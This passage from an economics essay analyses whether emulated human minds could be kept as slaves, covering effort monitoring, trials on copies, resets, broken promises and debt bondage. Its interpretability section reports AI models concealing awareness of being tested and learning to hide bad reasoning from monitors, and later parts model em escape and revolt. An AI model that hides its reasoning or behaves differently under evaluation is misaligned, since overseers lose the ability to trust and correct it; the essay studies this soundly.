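| 0.999 | 1.002 | 0.003 | 1.001 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

At q = 1, the owner only has to threaten a punishment as bad as the effort itself. The em works and the signal is never wrong, so he never carries out the threat and it costs him nothing. A reward would cost him 1 every time the em works. Even at q = 0.99, the expense of punishing hardly matters, because threats are cheaper unless punishment costs more than 99 times as much as reward.

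If the owner pays the em, it breaks even, since the reward just covers its effort. If he threatens it instead, the em is worse off by 1, which the owner keeps. This agrees with Barzel's analysis of an owner with no policing costs.

The result holds only if the em cannot leave, the owner knows how unpleasant the work is for that particular em, and fear does not make the em's work worse. The formulas assume the second condition by setting the unpleasantness at 1. Hanson doubts the third for complex jobs. Caplan replies that the modern evidence comes from free workers, who would quit if employers hurt them, and he points to Stalin's nuclear scientists, who worked in fear of execution and built a bomb quickly. That is only one case, and the Soviet state also gave its leading bomb scientists cars, country houses and large cash prizes after the first test in 1949.

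The formulas also don't explain why the em should believe the threat. In his first critique of Hanson's book, also on Econlib, Caplan says that owners can best make threats credible by enforcing them without mercy. But at q = 1 every em works, so none deserves punishment. To show that he meant the threat, an owner would have to hurt an em that had done its job, and the others would learn that working does not keep them safe.

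### What a trial measures

An owner who runs a one-day trial on thirty copies and applies the result to ten thousand workers gives up only 0.3 percent of one day's labor. Copies that start in the same state and receive the same input should behave identically, apart from any randomness built into the software, so most of the variation between them would come from the job.

That variation still limits what the owner can demand. Suppose thirty copies each spend a day translating different contracts and finish between 40 and 60 pages. Caplan's owner tells the rest to perform at their potential, but he has to choose a number. If he chooses the best result, 60, another copy trying just as hard has a 1 in 31 chance of beating it, so he will punish nearly all of them for getting difficult contracts. If he chooses the worst result, 40, only about 1 in 31 will fall short, but a copy with an easy contract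 can stop early, like a rice hand on a Georgia plantation who drew light ground. The owner could reduce the problem by testing each kind of contract separately, but this would cost more and work only for kinds he has seen before.

Peter McCluskey, who had reviewed *The Age of Em*, made a similar objection in a comment on Caplan's list. He thought employers could know ems' abilities very well only if tasks were fairly uniform and stayed that way over long periods of the ems' own lives. For example, an employer who tests an em on translating contracts learns little about how it would handle an angry client.

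Ability also changes with practice. Cardella and Depew found that people who had held back in the first period were less productive in the second, probably because they had practiced less. In reply to a reader of Caplan's first critique, Hanson pointed out that workers in many jobs learn useful things over time about their customers, tools and suppliers. An owner could copy an em after five years in such a job and test it again, but he would have to simulate its customers too. Trials seem likely to give a q close to 1 for short, repetitive jobs and a much lower q for the long, varied jobs where an owner would most want exceptional people.

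### Three years between checks

Once an owner knows what an em can do, he can tell how hard it is trying from its output, if he can judge that output. Copies help here too, because if two copies do the same job and one finishes half as much, bad luck cannot explain the difference, whereas a cotton picker could fall behind because his field was thin. But the owner would not notice if both copies slowed down equally, and running every job twice would double his costs.

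Someone also has to check the results, and McCluskey objects that ems would live too fast for this. He estimates that if a human owner checked performance once a day, an ordinary em would live three or four years between checks. This is roughly consistent with an em running a thousand times faster than a person, which would live about 2.7 years in a day. He compares such ems to sailors on the longest voyages of a few centuries ago, where he doesn't think slavery worked well. Top managers would run even faster and might do millennia of work between checks. He expects a company under close human control would change too slowly to compete.

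The comparison with sailors is not quite fair to Caplan, because a shipowner in London could not replay the voyage, while an em's owner could record everything and look at any hour he chose. But if the em works eight hours of each of its days, a human who spends eight hours reading its record at ordinary speed can cover only a thousandth of the 8,000 hours it works in one human day.

In the simple model, a thousandth may be enough. To make idling unattractive, the owner has to threaten a punishment a thousand times as large as before. But he also punishes ems by mistake only a thousandth as often, so his expected cost is unchanged. This holds only if a punishment a thousand times as large costs him no more than a thousand times as much. That is doubtful, because an em punished that severely might never work well again. The em would also have to keep fearing a punishment that could be years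 away.

An owner could instead hire em overseers that run as fast as the workers. In a comment on McCluskey's review, Hanson guessed that a typical em would earn about 10 percent more than it costs to run. At that margin, one overseer for every ten workers would cost as much as the owner could take from the workers, unless fear made them produce more than free ems would. A reader of *The Future of Slavery* considered a margin of 0.1 percent. An owner could then afford at most one overseer per thousand workers, who could watch each worker for about 29 seconds in an eight-hour day.

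An owner who used overseers would again have to worry about whether he could trust them. McCluskey thinks em managers would sympathize with em workers for the same reasons that human managers sympathize with human ones. An em that did not believe ems had experiences that mattered might be a harsher manager, but he asks what would make such an em care about its own future. If it didn't care, its owner's threats would not work on it.

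### Seeing every neuron

An owner could try to look inside the em instead of judging its output. Henry (2026), in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, distinguishes being unable to look inside a system from not yet understanding what one sees there. His example is *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons. Scientists have had its wiring diagram since the 1980s and still argue about what it does and why.

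Artificial neural networks are the closest thing to an em that anyone can examine today, since researchers who have a network's files can read the state of every part of it. But fully explaining how a network works has proved difficult. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team at the AI company Anthropic had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but has now moved much of its effort to safety work that could pay off within about eighteen months. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describe a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

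Researchers have had more success translating a network's internal activity into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that trains two copies of a language model. One copy receives a snapshot of the original model's activity, a long list of numbers, and learns to describe it in ordinary English. The other receives only the description and learns to rebuild the numbers. If the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, the description must contain much of the information in the snapshot, though the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or readable.

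Anthropic used the method to examine its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. An owner running trials on copies would want to know this. Lindsey reports that such translations are now the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defense. The need for them is growing because newer models can solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning.

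These methods would carry over to ems only in part. An em's owner could record all its neurons, change one, and run the same minute again, which no neuroscientist can do with a living brain. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made their translators by retraining copies of a language model, and nobody knows how to retrain a copied brain to describe another copy's activity. A language model also passes information through a fixed series of layers, which gives researchers an obvious place to take the snapshot. Brains have loops and chemical signals, and their connections change as they learn, so a translator that worked on an em might misread it months later.

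In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata is much more hopeful about artificial networks. One famous neuron in an image network responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars, and many researchers concluded that networks mix unrelated concepts arbitrarily. Cammarata blames flawed early designs and weak tools for studying them. He reports that with ordinary design improvements, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in an image network's last layer became easy to interpret. But an em's owner could not use the same remedy, because a brain redesigned to be more readable would no longer be an emulation of the original person.

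Hanson's scenario assumes that ems stay hard to understand for a long time. Tom West, a reader of Caplan's first critique, could not imagine anyone emulating a brain without first understanding its parts vastly better. He added that researchers would then have an infinite number of beings to experiment on. This second point is strong because trials on copies could teach people to read brains. An owner might therefore be able to read little of an em's mind in the first years and much more later.

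### What brain scans reveal

Neuroscientists already try to read effort and intention from living people, with limited success. Pupils widen during harder mental work, but they also widen with fear, so they are a poor guide to the effort of someone working under threat. In 2007 John-Dylan Haynes and colleagues asked people to decide privately whether to add or subtract two numbers. Using brain scans taken before the numbers appeared, they could identify the choice about 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. If readings of effort were no more accurate than that, rewards would still be cheaper than threats for an owner with k = 3, at 1.75 against 2.25. The owner of an emulated mind would have far more detailed data than a scanner provides, but more data also creates more opportunities for error.

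*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where activity predicted emotional scenes, because it tested many places without correcting for chance matches. An em has about 86 billion neurons. If its owner tested each one for a link with planning to escape, and each test had a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, he would find about 86,000 false matches even if the em had never thought of escaping.

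According to Méloux and colleagues, several popular methods for explaining artificial networks produce plausible explanations even of untrained networks with random connections. They also note that a given brain system serves more than one mental function. Activity that occurs when someone plans an escape might also occur when they plan a holiday.

### Would it run?

In his list, Caplan treats ability as the only thing owners need to know. He deals with intention mainly through the choice of whom to copy. In his first critique, he suggests that ems would mostly be copies of the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who serve their employers without complaint. Caplan says slaveholders sent rebellious slaves to "breakers" to frighten them, and an owner of such ems would save that cost.

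Selecting for docility might cost an owner more than Caplan expects. In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson reports that, of the standard personality traits, docility goes most strongly with neuroticism, and also with agreeableness and a lack of openness. Of these, only agreeableness suggests a more productive worker in most jobs today. An owner could compare candidates by running trials of each, but he would have to tell a docile person from someone acting docile, which Hugh Auld failed to do when he was very pleased with Frederick Douglass in the weeks before Douglass escaped.

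An owner can test his ems with a staged temptation, such as an unlocked door. If the ems know that 99 of every 100 unlocked doors are staged, an em will try one only if the value it places on freedom is more than 99 times the harm of the punishment. Nearly every copy will stay at its desk. The owner gets obedience, which may be all he wants, but he cannot tell the ems that are content from those that are waiting for a door they know is not a trap.

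The owner could instead inspect each em for a plan to escape. If 100 of his 100,000 ems intend to escape, a detector that is right 99 percent of the time catches 99 of them but also accuses 999 innocent ems, so about ten of every eleven accusations are false. The same accuracy in detecting effort was enough to make threats cost him almost nothing. If he replaces every suspect with an earlier copy, he loses the experience of about ten loyal workers for each em that intended to escape.

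Punishing ems for what the detector finds could make the detector less accurate. Henry mentions an OpenAI finding that language models learn to hide bad thoughts if training penalizes them for writing such thoughts down. An em that suffered whenever it thought about the door might learn to plan in terms the detector did not recognize.

Ems' speed also makes their intentions harder to police than their effort. An owner who reads an em's record at the end of the day can still punish it for idling, but if it has escaped, he is too late to punish it. An em running at a thousand times human speed could spend a subjective year preparing its escape in under nine hours, while its owner slept.

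## Resetting and copying: what happens to promises, learning and resistance

An owner who cannot tell which of his ems is planning to escape could return all of them to an earlier save before any plan got far. An em running at a thousand times human speed lives through a day in about 86 seconds, so software would have to do the resetting. A reset changes what an em remembers, which affects what the owner has to pay for its work and how much he has to fear from it. He would not learn from the reset how hard the em has been working or what it wants.

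### A fresh worker every morning

The simplest use of a reset is to raise output rather than to prevent resistance. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, points out that people work much worse when tired, distracted or bored, and not at all when asleep. An owner who saves an em regularly can start a copy from the moment when it was at its best whenever a short task comes up, then delete the copy and use the hardware for the next task. For a longer job, he can let an em read up on the case, save it again, and start a fresh copy for each part of the work. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour.

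Hanson calls such copies "spurs". A spur is created at the start of a workday and ends or retires by the end of the day. In his scenario, spurs do most of the work, and he estimates that they cut costs by a factor of two or three. Both estimates are guesses because the technology does not exist.

An unwilling worker's mood matters as much as his rest. The owner could choose a save from a morning when the em had just had good news, or from before it learned that it had an owner. Frederick Douglass remembered Hugh Auld's six cents, and he saved for months before he escaped. An em reset to the same morning every night couldn't build up savings or a grudge, or plan an escape that took more than a day to prepare.

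However, the reset erases only the em's own memory. A note hidden in a client's file or a message to a free em outside would survive it. The em also keeps every grievance it had when the owner saved it. If the saved em would try a certain door at ten o'clock, a thousand copies given the same morning will all try it at ten, and again tomorrow. The owner has the advantage of remembering the first attempt, so he can lock the door.

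### Making the same offer a hundred times

In the earlier example of self-hire, the owner charged his carpenter a fee of 35 because he did not know the man could pay 55. Suppose the carpenter is an em. The owner asks for 60, and when the em refuses, he resets it to the moment before he asked and tries 55. A human carpenter would soon learn that refusing lowers the fee, but the em can't, because it remembers none of the earlier offers. The owner therefore gets the highest fee it will accept. He can test threats, arguments and lies in the same way, and once he finds one that works, he can use it on every copy of that save.

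The short story "Lena" (2021), by qntm, the pen name of Sam Hughes, imagines this in detail. It is written as an encyclopedia article about the first scan of a human brain that could run as software, made in 2031. After years of trial and error, its users have found that it cooperates best when told that the date is the second quarter of 2033. An earlier date makes it suspicious, because its virtual surroundings are too good, and a much later one makes it want to know what has happened in the world. The story shows how little the user would need to understand about the brain, though it is not evidence that this would work.

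An em that knew about the method could defend itself by deciding never to pay more than, say, 45. Every copy would reach the same decision, and the owner could not wear the em down by repetition because each copy would start fresh. In principle, the owner would then have to settle for 45. But he could keep trying new approaches until one succeeded, so the defense looks weak for all but the most stubborn ems.

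In *Robin's Turing Test*, on Bet On It, Caplan expects people to treat ems about as they treat video game characters. Players reload a saved game without qualms to see what happens if they shoot somebody. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, raise the possibility that repeating an experience creates more of it. If so, an owner who tries a hundred threats on one save has frightened someone a hundred times, even though the surviving copy remembers only one threat.

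### Punishment without lasting damage

Resets could also lower k, the cost of punishing relative to rewarding in Dari-Mattiacci's model. In the earlier examples k was 3 because whipping damages the worker, but the owner could undo most of that damage by resetting him to the minute before the whipping. If k falls to 0.5 and the owner's signal of effort is right only 60 percent of the time, the expected cost of punishing falls from 6 to 1, while rewards still cost 3. The owner then switches from rewards to threats, although he can see the em's effort no better than before. Resets could therefore end the use of rewards in jobs where inspection had not.

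But an em reset to the minute before its punishment remembers that it idled and that nothing happened. Unless it notices the missing time, it has good reason to idle again. The owner can tell it about the punishment or play it a recording, but he could have faked the recording. If he lets the em keep the memory, he keeps both the deterrent and the damage. He could punish one copy in front of the others and then delete it, but the others would be frightened, and if Fenoaltea is right about fear, they would do careful work badly.

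Deletion may not frighten them much either. In Hanson's scenario, ems think of a copy that ends after a short task as a part of themselves they have chosen not to remember, and do not regard its end as death. An owner who picked ems with this attitude because they make good short-lived workers could hardly threaten them with deletion, and would have to use pain instead.

*Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg 2014) surveys the moral questions that such copying raises. In an interview for Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg described death as bad for several connected reasons, including the suffering it may involve and the irreversible end of someone's experience and identity. A destroyed em restored from a backup loses only what it has lived through since the backup, and he thinks such a "partial death" does not seem as bad. But he also holds that an em's suffering is as bad as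 a human's. Erasing an em's memory of a punishment shortens its suffering and spares the owner a damaged worker, but the em still suffered during the punishment.

### The cost of forgetting

Every reset also destroys whatever skill the em has gained since the save. The owner loses more in jobs where people improve faster.

Take an em that settles insurance claims. A fresh copy, started each morning from the same good save, settles 20 claims a day for a given amount of computing. An em that works continuously also has to sleep and get through its dull afternoons, so on its first day it settles only 10 for the same money, in line with Hanson's lower estimate. But it learns. Suppose each day of experience adds a fraction g of its starting output, so that on day t it settles

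10[1 + g(t − 1)]

claims. Over a job lasting T days, its daily average is

10[1 + g(T − 1)/2]

This reaches 20 when g = 2/(T − 1). For a job of 201 days, the break-even rate is therefore 1 percent a day.

| Daily gain from experience | Continuous em, day 201 | Continuous em, daily average | Em reset every day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 20 | 15 | 20 |
| 1% | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| 2% | 50 | 30 | 20 |

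The shorter the job, the faster the em has to learn for continuous employment to match resetting. On a 41-day job, resetting settles more claims unless experience adds more than 5 percent a day. If fresh copies have a threefold advantage instead of a twofold one, the break-even rate for the longer job doubles to 2 percent. But a fresh copy knows nothing about yesterday's claims. If a copy with the twofold advantage has to spend a quarter of each day reading the files, it settles only 15 claims, and the break-even rate for the longer job falls to 0.5 percent. The straight-line assumption favors continuous employment, since learning usually slows down as people get good at something.

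An owner can combine these two arrangements. He can let one em learn the job for a hundred days, save it, and start all his daily copies from the new save. At a gain of 1 percent a day, the trainee doubles its skill in that time, so a fresh copy of it settles 40 claims a day. While learning, it settled about 500 fewer claims than daily resets would have, but a hundred copies make up this shortfall in about a quarter of a day. The owner can also train many copies and keep the best one. Shulman imagines trying different teaching methods on thousands or millions of copies, using the most successful as the model for the next generation, and deleting the rest to free the hardware.

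This works well when ten thousand copies all need the same lesson, but badly when each has to learn something different, such as the habits of a particular client. The owner would then have to keep ten thousand ems running long enough to learn, and save each one separately.

Such ems would also have time to accumulate grievances. An em that spends a year getting to know a client may come to hate its owner during that year, and a reset would erase both the knowledge and the hatred. Erasing only the hatred would require selective brain editing, which goes beyond the limited tweaks that Hanson assumes people could make to the first ems. Resets are therefore least useful for long, varied jobs, which are also the hardest to inspect.

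In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson bases a moral rule on the same loss. He suggests that deleting an em is at worst like damaging property if other copies exist, but that deleting the last copy should count as murder because it deprives everyone else of a unique store of knowledge and experience. By this standard, deleting a claims em falls somewhere in between if its backup is missing its last two hundred days. Aaronson also explores a speculative theory that would make it impossible to back up a biological brain this way. Even if that theory is right, an owner could still copy and reset whatever software a scan produced.

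### Promises to someone who will not remember them

An owner with a saved copy can break the same promise over and over. The carpenter who would go free after ten years was worth 307 to his owner, because the hope of freedom raised the yearly gain from 25 to 50. If the carpenter is an em, the owner can make the promise and, after each year of work, return the em to the moment when it heard the promise. The em always believes it has ten years to go, and works accordingly. Over twenty years the owner collects 50 a year, worth about 426, and never frees anyone. To do this, he has to keep the em from learning the date.

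This depends on deception. An em that knows its owner can do this cannot tell whether it is living through its first year or its fifteenth attempt at it. It also cannot rely on the owner's fear of losing its cooperation, because although McDonogh's slaves would have remembered a broken promise, the em would forget it, and so would all the other ems it might have warned. If the em therefore ignores the promise, the owner has to go back to supervising it, which earns 25 a year, worth 213.

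An honest owner suffers from this too. He would have kept his word and made 307, but he can't prove in advance that he will keep it, so the power to reset costs him 94. He would gain by paying someone any sum below 94 to take that power away.

Historical slaves sometimes had a guard of this kind, such as the Maryland broker's deed at the county court or the Cuban right to a fixed price. Protecting an em's bargain would be harder because the guard would need to control every saved copy. An owner with one hidden file could run the em on a private machine without anyone knowing. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, argues that the protection of emulated minds will depend on institutions, and that several competing ones would be better than one. Competition seems especially valuable here, since a single registry that held everyone's saves could break every promise it guarded.

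Courts would also have to decide what the promise meant. Sandberg asked in Live Science whether a contract applies to both copies when one party is duplicated. If an owner copies the carpenter in its ninth year, he might have to release both copies the following year, or he might be allowed to release one and keep the other.

Resets could sometimes make promises easier to believe. Hanson describes a "safe", a sealed environment that holds two short-lived copies and lets out only a single bit, a yes or a no. The owner could put his private records into one, together with a copy of the em. The copy reads the records, checks whether he released the last em on time, sends out its answer and ends. He can safely show it everything because it will take none of his secrets away. Shulman suggests something similar for arms treaties, with inspectors who are regularly reset to a saved state so that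 they cannot pass on what they learned about the country they inspected. In either case the em has to trust that the safe is real and the records are complete, which a captive em has little reason to do.

The owner could also pay someone the owner doesn't control. In Hanson's book, ems belong to clans, each consisting of all the copies of one original person, and they trust their clan more than people today trust their families. A free clan could collect the wages of a worker that remembers nothing, and refuse to supply more workers if the money stopped. An enslaved em would have this protection only if its clan knew where it was.

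Even if someone enforced the owner's promises, an em might not be persuaded by one, because it could doubt that the conversation was real. Suppose the owner tests offers on copies that he deletes as soon as they answer, and runs 99 of these trials for every real offer. An em that knows this will value any promised reward at a hundredth of its face value. At a signal quality of 0.9, a reward of 1.25 is enough if the em fully believes it, so the owner would have to offer 125. The em would discount his threats by the same factor, unless he also carried them out in the trials.

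Hanson thinks that ems in unusual situations will suspect they are in a simulation and will therefore be especially loyal and reliable. That would help an owner who worries that ems will escape through an unlocked door, but not one who wants ems to work for their freedom. Release is also an unusual situation, so a freed em might assume that its owner was testing how it behaved when it thought it was free.

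### Copying someone who is willing

All of this assumes that the em would rather not do the work. A planter had to manage whoever he had bought or inherited, but the owner of ems needs only one suitable person, whom he can copy a million times. In Dari-Mattiacci's formula, making an effort costs the worker 1. If it costs c instead, the smallest reward that works is

c/(2q − 1)

At a signal quality (q) of 0.6, a worker who finds the job as unpleasant as before needs a reward of 5, and one who barely minds it (c = 0.1) needs 0.5. A worker who would gladly do the job for nothing needs no reward or threat at any q, so the owner loses nothing by being unable to see how hard the worker tries.

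Hanson has long expected extreme selection. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The next step in evolution?* (2010), he wrote that investors might make trillions of copies of a few dozen people, and that the most successful ems would accept death, long hours and wages near subsistence. He thought some might really come to prefer such a life, but that most would at first manage it through "strong delusory self-control". The difference matters to an owner because someone who likes the work needs no managing, while someone who has talked himself into liking it may stop believing it.

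Shulman gives more respectable reasons why a person might agree to work as a string of short-lived copies. Some people agree with the philosopher Derek Parfit that psychological continuity is what matters in survival. They might consider being deleted and replaced by last night's copy no worse than waking up with no memory of a wild party. Others might care about their own survival in the ordinary way but care more about a cause, like a soldier who would die for her country a hundred million times if other copies could take up her life's projects. Shulman calls a group of related ems with such attitudes a superorganism. He expects superorganisms to dominate an unregulated market because, when wages barely cover the cost of hardware, a line of ems that is even modestly more productive can outbid the rest for that hardware.

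Shulman's evidence that people hold such views is thin. In a 2009 survey, philosophers considered a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. A little over a third accepted or leaned toward the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought he dies. He notes that the question was about someone's future self, not about a sibling copy who carries on while the original person ends. The philosophers also had nothing at stake in their answers.

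Willingness may not last. Someone may sincerely agree on Monday morning that one of two copies of him should be deleted at five o'clock, and still object at five when he turns out to be that copy. Shulman acknowledges that experience could change a copy's values, and proposes that it consent in advance to being deleted before its values have time to drift. This seems reasonable for an hour of routine work, and the owner could check it by running a few copies to the end and seeing whether any protested. He could not run this check on work that nobody has done before.

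In "Lena", the scanned man is cheerful when he wakes, which is one reason so many people use him. He does menial work well at first, but the quality drops after 200 to 300 subjective hours, and he openly revolts within another hundred. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how resets and selection could support each other. Three hundred hours is less than two weeks. An em that improved by 1 percent a day would average only about 5 percent above its starting output over ten days, so an owner would lose little learning by resetting it before its mood turned. He would lose much more in a job that takes years to learn, so there he would have to rely on its goodwill lasting.

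Volunteers may also set conditions. In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson replies that the first scans will destroy the brain, so the people scanned must either expect decent treatment as ems or be killed against their will. If a volunteer expects decent treatment, every copy will wake up with that expectation. By resetting a copy, the owner can erase anything that happened to it after the scan, but not the expectation it started with. If he doesn't intend to keep his side of the agreement, he has to hide this from each new copy for as long as it runs.

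## Which concessions would survive accurate measurement

An owner who knew exactly what each em could do, and how hard it was trying, could withdraw some concessions without deceiving anyone. A rice planter let his strongest man have the afternoon free because the man would otherwise have hidden his strength. The owner of an em could find its limit by testing copies, then set a quota that took the whole day. He also wouldn't need prizes like Thomas Stevens's old hat, and he could raise the fee a self-hired worker paid him until it took everything the worker earned above upkeep.

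Most of the concessions in the historical record had more than one cause, however, and some had little to do with measurement.

| Concession | What sustained it | If the owner knew ability and effort perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Free time after a fixed task | Hidden ability, and resistance to larger tasks | It would last only where resistance still worked |
| Self-hire for a fixed fee | Unseen effort, and the worker's knowledge of where to find work | The fee would rise, but the worker might still choose his jobs |
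| Freedom for skilled craftsmen | Unseen effort, or careful work that fear spoils | It depends on which cause mattered |
| Pay for picking cotton on Sundays | Custom | No direct effect |
| The Cuban right to a fixed price | Law | No direct effect |

The craftsmen are the hardest case because the records are not enough to distinguish Dari-Mattiacci's explanation from Fenoaltea's, and the two explanations differ most in what they predict for an owner who measures effort perfectly.

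### When frightened work is worth less

With a perfect signal (q = 1), a threat costs the owner nothing and a reward costs him 1, the amount that compensates the em for its effort. This comparison assumes that the em does equally good work either way. Let V_R be the value of a day's work done for a reward and V_F the value of a day's work done out of fear. The owner keeps V_R − 1 if he pays and V_F if he threatens, so he should pay when

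V_R − V_F > 1

An em that designs bridges might do work worth 10 a day when its owner pays it 1 a day, and 8.5 when he threatens it instead. He would then make 9 by paying and 8.5 by threatening. If threats lowered the value of the work only to 9.5, he would make more by threatening.

For a less accurate signal, the expected costs of reward and punishment in Dari-Mattiacci's model give a more general condition. Rewarded work must be worth more than frightened work by over

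1 + (1 − k)(1 − q)/(2q − 1)

When punishing costs three times as much as rewarding (k = 3), the required difference is 0.75 at q = 0.9 and rises to 1 as the signal becomes perfect. If resets have cut k to 0.5, the required difference falls from 2 at q = 0.6 to 1 with a perfect signal. So an owner who can punish cheaply has a stronger reason to offer rewards once he can measure effort well, because the rewards can be smaller.

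Better measurement brings the required difference to 1 in both cases but cannot remove it. It also cannot repair the damage that fear does, since watching a frightened em more closely would show the owner exactly how much worse its bridges are without making them better. Measurement can help when bad work comes from cutting corners, as when a field hand chops down young cotton plants to keep up his pace. An owner who could see care as well as speed could punish that too. Only the loss that a frightened worker cannot make up by trying harder would still give the owner a reason to pay.

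The owner might be able to reduce that part by altering the em. Some musicians take beta blockers before an audition, which steady their hands without making the audition matter any less to them. A change to an em would have to be just as selective, since threats would not work on an em that no longer minded punishment. But a partial fix could be enough. In the bridge example, recovering 0.6 of the 1.5 lost to fear would make threats the better choice. This might be one of the limited tweaks that Hanson thinks would be possible from the start, and an owner could search for it by trying thousands of changes on copies.

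*Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) describes the general danger as a multipolar trap, in which competitors each sacrifice something they value to gain an advantage, and those who refuse fall behind. Spare resources, physical limits and coordination can slow this down, but Alexander expects technology to weaken all of them. One of his examples of a physical limit is that slaves denied food or sleep do less work, so an owner's self-interest stops him short of the worst treatment. But a drug that calmed overstressed slaves would let him treat them worse with less loss of work.

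Alexander also treats the harsh slavery of the American South as inefficient, a view he takes from Moes. This view fits skilled trades better than cotton. Inland planters whipped people whose baskets were too light, without needing a law to make them. In that kind of work, the physical limits gave slaves very little protection, long before anyone had the technology to remove those limits.

Hanson and Caplan also disagree mainly about how much fear harms creative work. In their June 2016 exchange on Econlib, Hanson compares ems to the few hundred most productive people alive and asks who thinks torture would make such people more productive in the long run. Caplan replies that he does, if they are not free to quit. He sets aside the low output of Soviet and Nazi labor camps, arguing that their main purpose was to crush enemies. That is reasonable, but it leaves him with few examples of terror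 producing good creative work besides the Soviet bomb program, which also used rewards. An em's owner would not have to rely on history, because he could pay half the copies, frighten the other half and compare the quality of their bridges.

### Judgment, sabotage and revolt

An owner can know that an em is working as hard as it can without knowing whether it is doing its most valuable job. Suppose the em earns him 100 a year in the job he gave it, but has noticed that one of its clients would pay 130 for different work. He cannot punish it for keeping quiet about an opportunity he doesn't know about. If he promises it a third of any increase it finds, he gains 20 and the em gains 10.

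Copying makes this kind of concession cheaper for the owner. When an idea would work for every copy, he can pay one em for it and give it to ten thousand others without paying them. He would have to pay each of them only if each had its own clients and opportunities.

The risk of sabotage gives an owner another reason to be generous, because a record of effort does not show what an em intends. If one resentful em in a thousand destroys files worth 5,000 each year, resentment costs the owner an average of 5 per em, and he would gain by preventing it for less than that. But he would have to know what prevents resentment. When Hugh Auld gave Frederick Douglass six cents of his own wages, Douglass only became more discontented.

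Revolt is rarer and does much more damage. Caplan argues that even a small risk would soon become a large one because ems run so fast. They would live through millennia in a human year, so if each generation had a 0.5 percent chance of seizing humanity's property, the chance over a human year would be about 40 percent. He is arguing against Hanson's hope that humans could live as comfortable retirees in an em economy. He thinks docile slaves would not organize a rebellion, but an owner who was less sure of their docility could apply the same arithmetic. At about a hundred generations a year, treatment that cut the risk per generation to 0.05 percent would cut the yearly risk to about 5 percent.

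A single owner would still have little reason to pay for that treatment. A general revolt would ruin generous owners along with cruel ones, so each would prefer that the others pay. They would probably need a law that bound them all, and Caplan doubts that one would pass. He argues that empathy evolved mainly to help humans cooperate, so most people would feel little empathy for ems.

### Hanson's four packages

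An owner can choose which concessions to keep and which to drop. *The Future of Slavery* groups the rights over a person's pain, actions and income into four packages.

Under full control, the owner decides what the worker does and uses pain, or the threat of it, to make him do it. Hanson's examples include silver mining and advancing on a simple war front. Under mixed control, the worker makes many decisions about how to do the job, rarely suffers pain, and can earn some extra income or status. This was more common for domestic slaves and for those who could easily escape or do damage. Under the debt package, the worker owes a payment but mostly chooses his own job, home and way of life, and the creditor can use pain only in rare situations. Self-hire came close to this, although Hugh Auld could cancel the arrangement at any time. Under ransom, the owner sells the rights back to the worker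 and his associates, often on credit from someone better placed to motivate and monitor him.

Hanson grants that full control might suit some jobs in so large an economy. But he expects most ems to do complex jobs, for which mixed control or debt would be more efficient. He doubts that legal ownership would add much to either, since slavery hurts motivation, and concludes that "debt should be good enough." He adds that an em whose income fell could run more slowly and so cost less to keep, an alternative to slavery that poor people in the past did not have.

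A reader of the essay made a related point about profit. If an em earns only 0.1 percent more than it costs to run, an owner whose bad treatment lowers its output by 0.1 percent loses all his profit. This is a good argument against slavery in jobs where fear lowers output. But where fear raises output, the thin margin favors the slaveholder, since a 1 percent increase would make his profit about eleven times as large.

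Caplan argues that an owner who has accurate information and whose workers cannot quit has no selfish reason to move away from full control. The condition for rewards suggests he is right about routine jobs. For complex jobs, he must also assume that fear does little harm to the work, and better information about ability does not make that assumption more likely to be true.

The debt package can also be much worse than described. By Hanson's figures, about 0.3 percent of the world's people are in slavery today, mostly through debt bondage. These people owe money, but few choose their own job and home.

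### Legally free and owing everything

Barzel found that, without policing costs, a slave and a free man who owes everything he can earn would do the same work and consume the same things. He thought that creditors took debtors as slaves because ownership made it cheaper to ensure that they worked and paid. Neither Hanson nor Caplan draws the implication for emulations, which is that a lender who could see everything an em did and earned would not need to own it. Perfect measurement would therefore remove both an owner's reason to make concessions and his reason to insist on ownership.

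The em might gain nothing from buying itself. Suppose it produces 100 a year, costs 40 to run, and can go on working indefinitely. At 10 percent interest, its owner would sell it to itself for 600, the present value of 60 a year forever. Interest on that debt would take the em's whole surplus of 60 a year, so the debt would never shrink, whereas Barzel's carpenter could have finished paying after twenty years. The em would be legally free, but its choice of how hard to work would be, in Barzel's words, "limited to a single point".

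How much the em owes would matter more than whether it is legally free. Barzel says that effort varies continuously between the slave's level and the free man's, depending on a person's wealth or debt. An em that owed 300 would pay 30 in interest and could spend the other 30 on shorter hours or faster hardware. In practice, Barzel says, nobody could owe as much as a slave was worth and remain free, so even the poorest free people were considerably better off than slaves. If accurate measurement made such debts possible, some free people could have almost nothing and be only slightly better off than slaves.

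A lender would face the same limits as an owner. If the em designed better bridges when it had something to gain, he would do well to charge less than 60 in interest. He would also have to decide who bore the risk of a fall in wages. If competition from other copies cut the value of the em's output from 100 to 50, an owner would earn less. But an em in debt would have 10 left after its running costs and still owe 60 in interest, much as Douglass owed three dollars in a week of rain.

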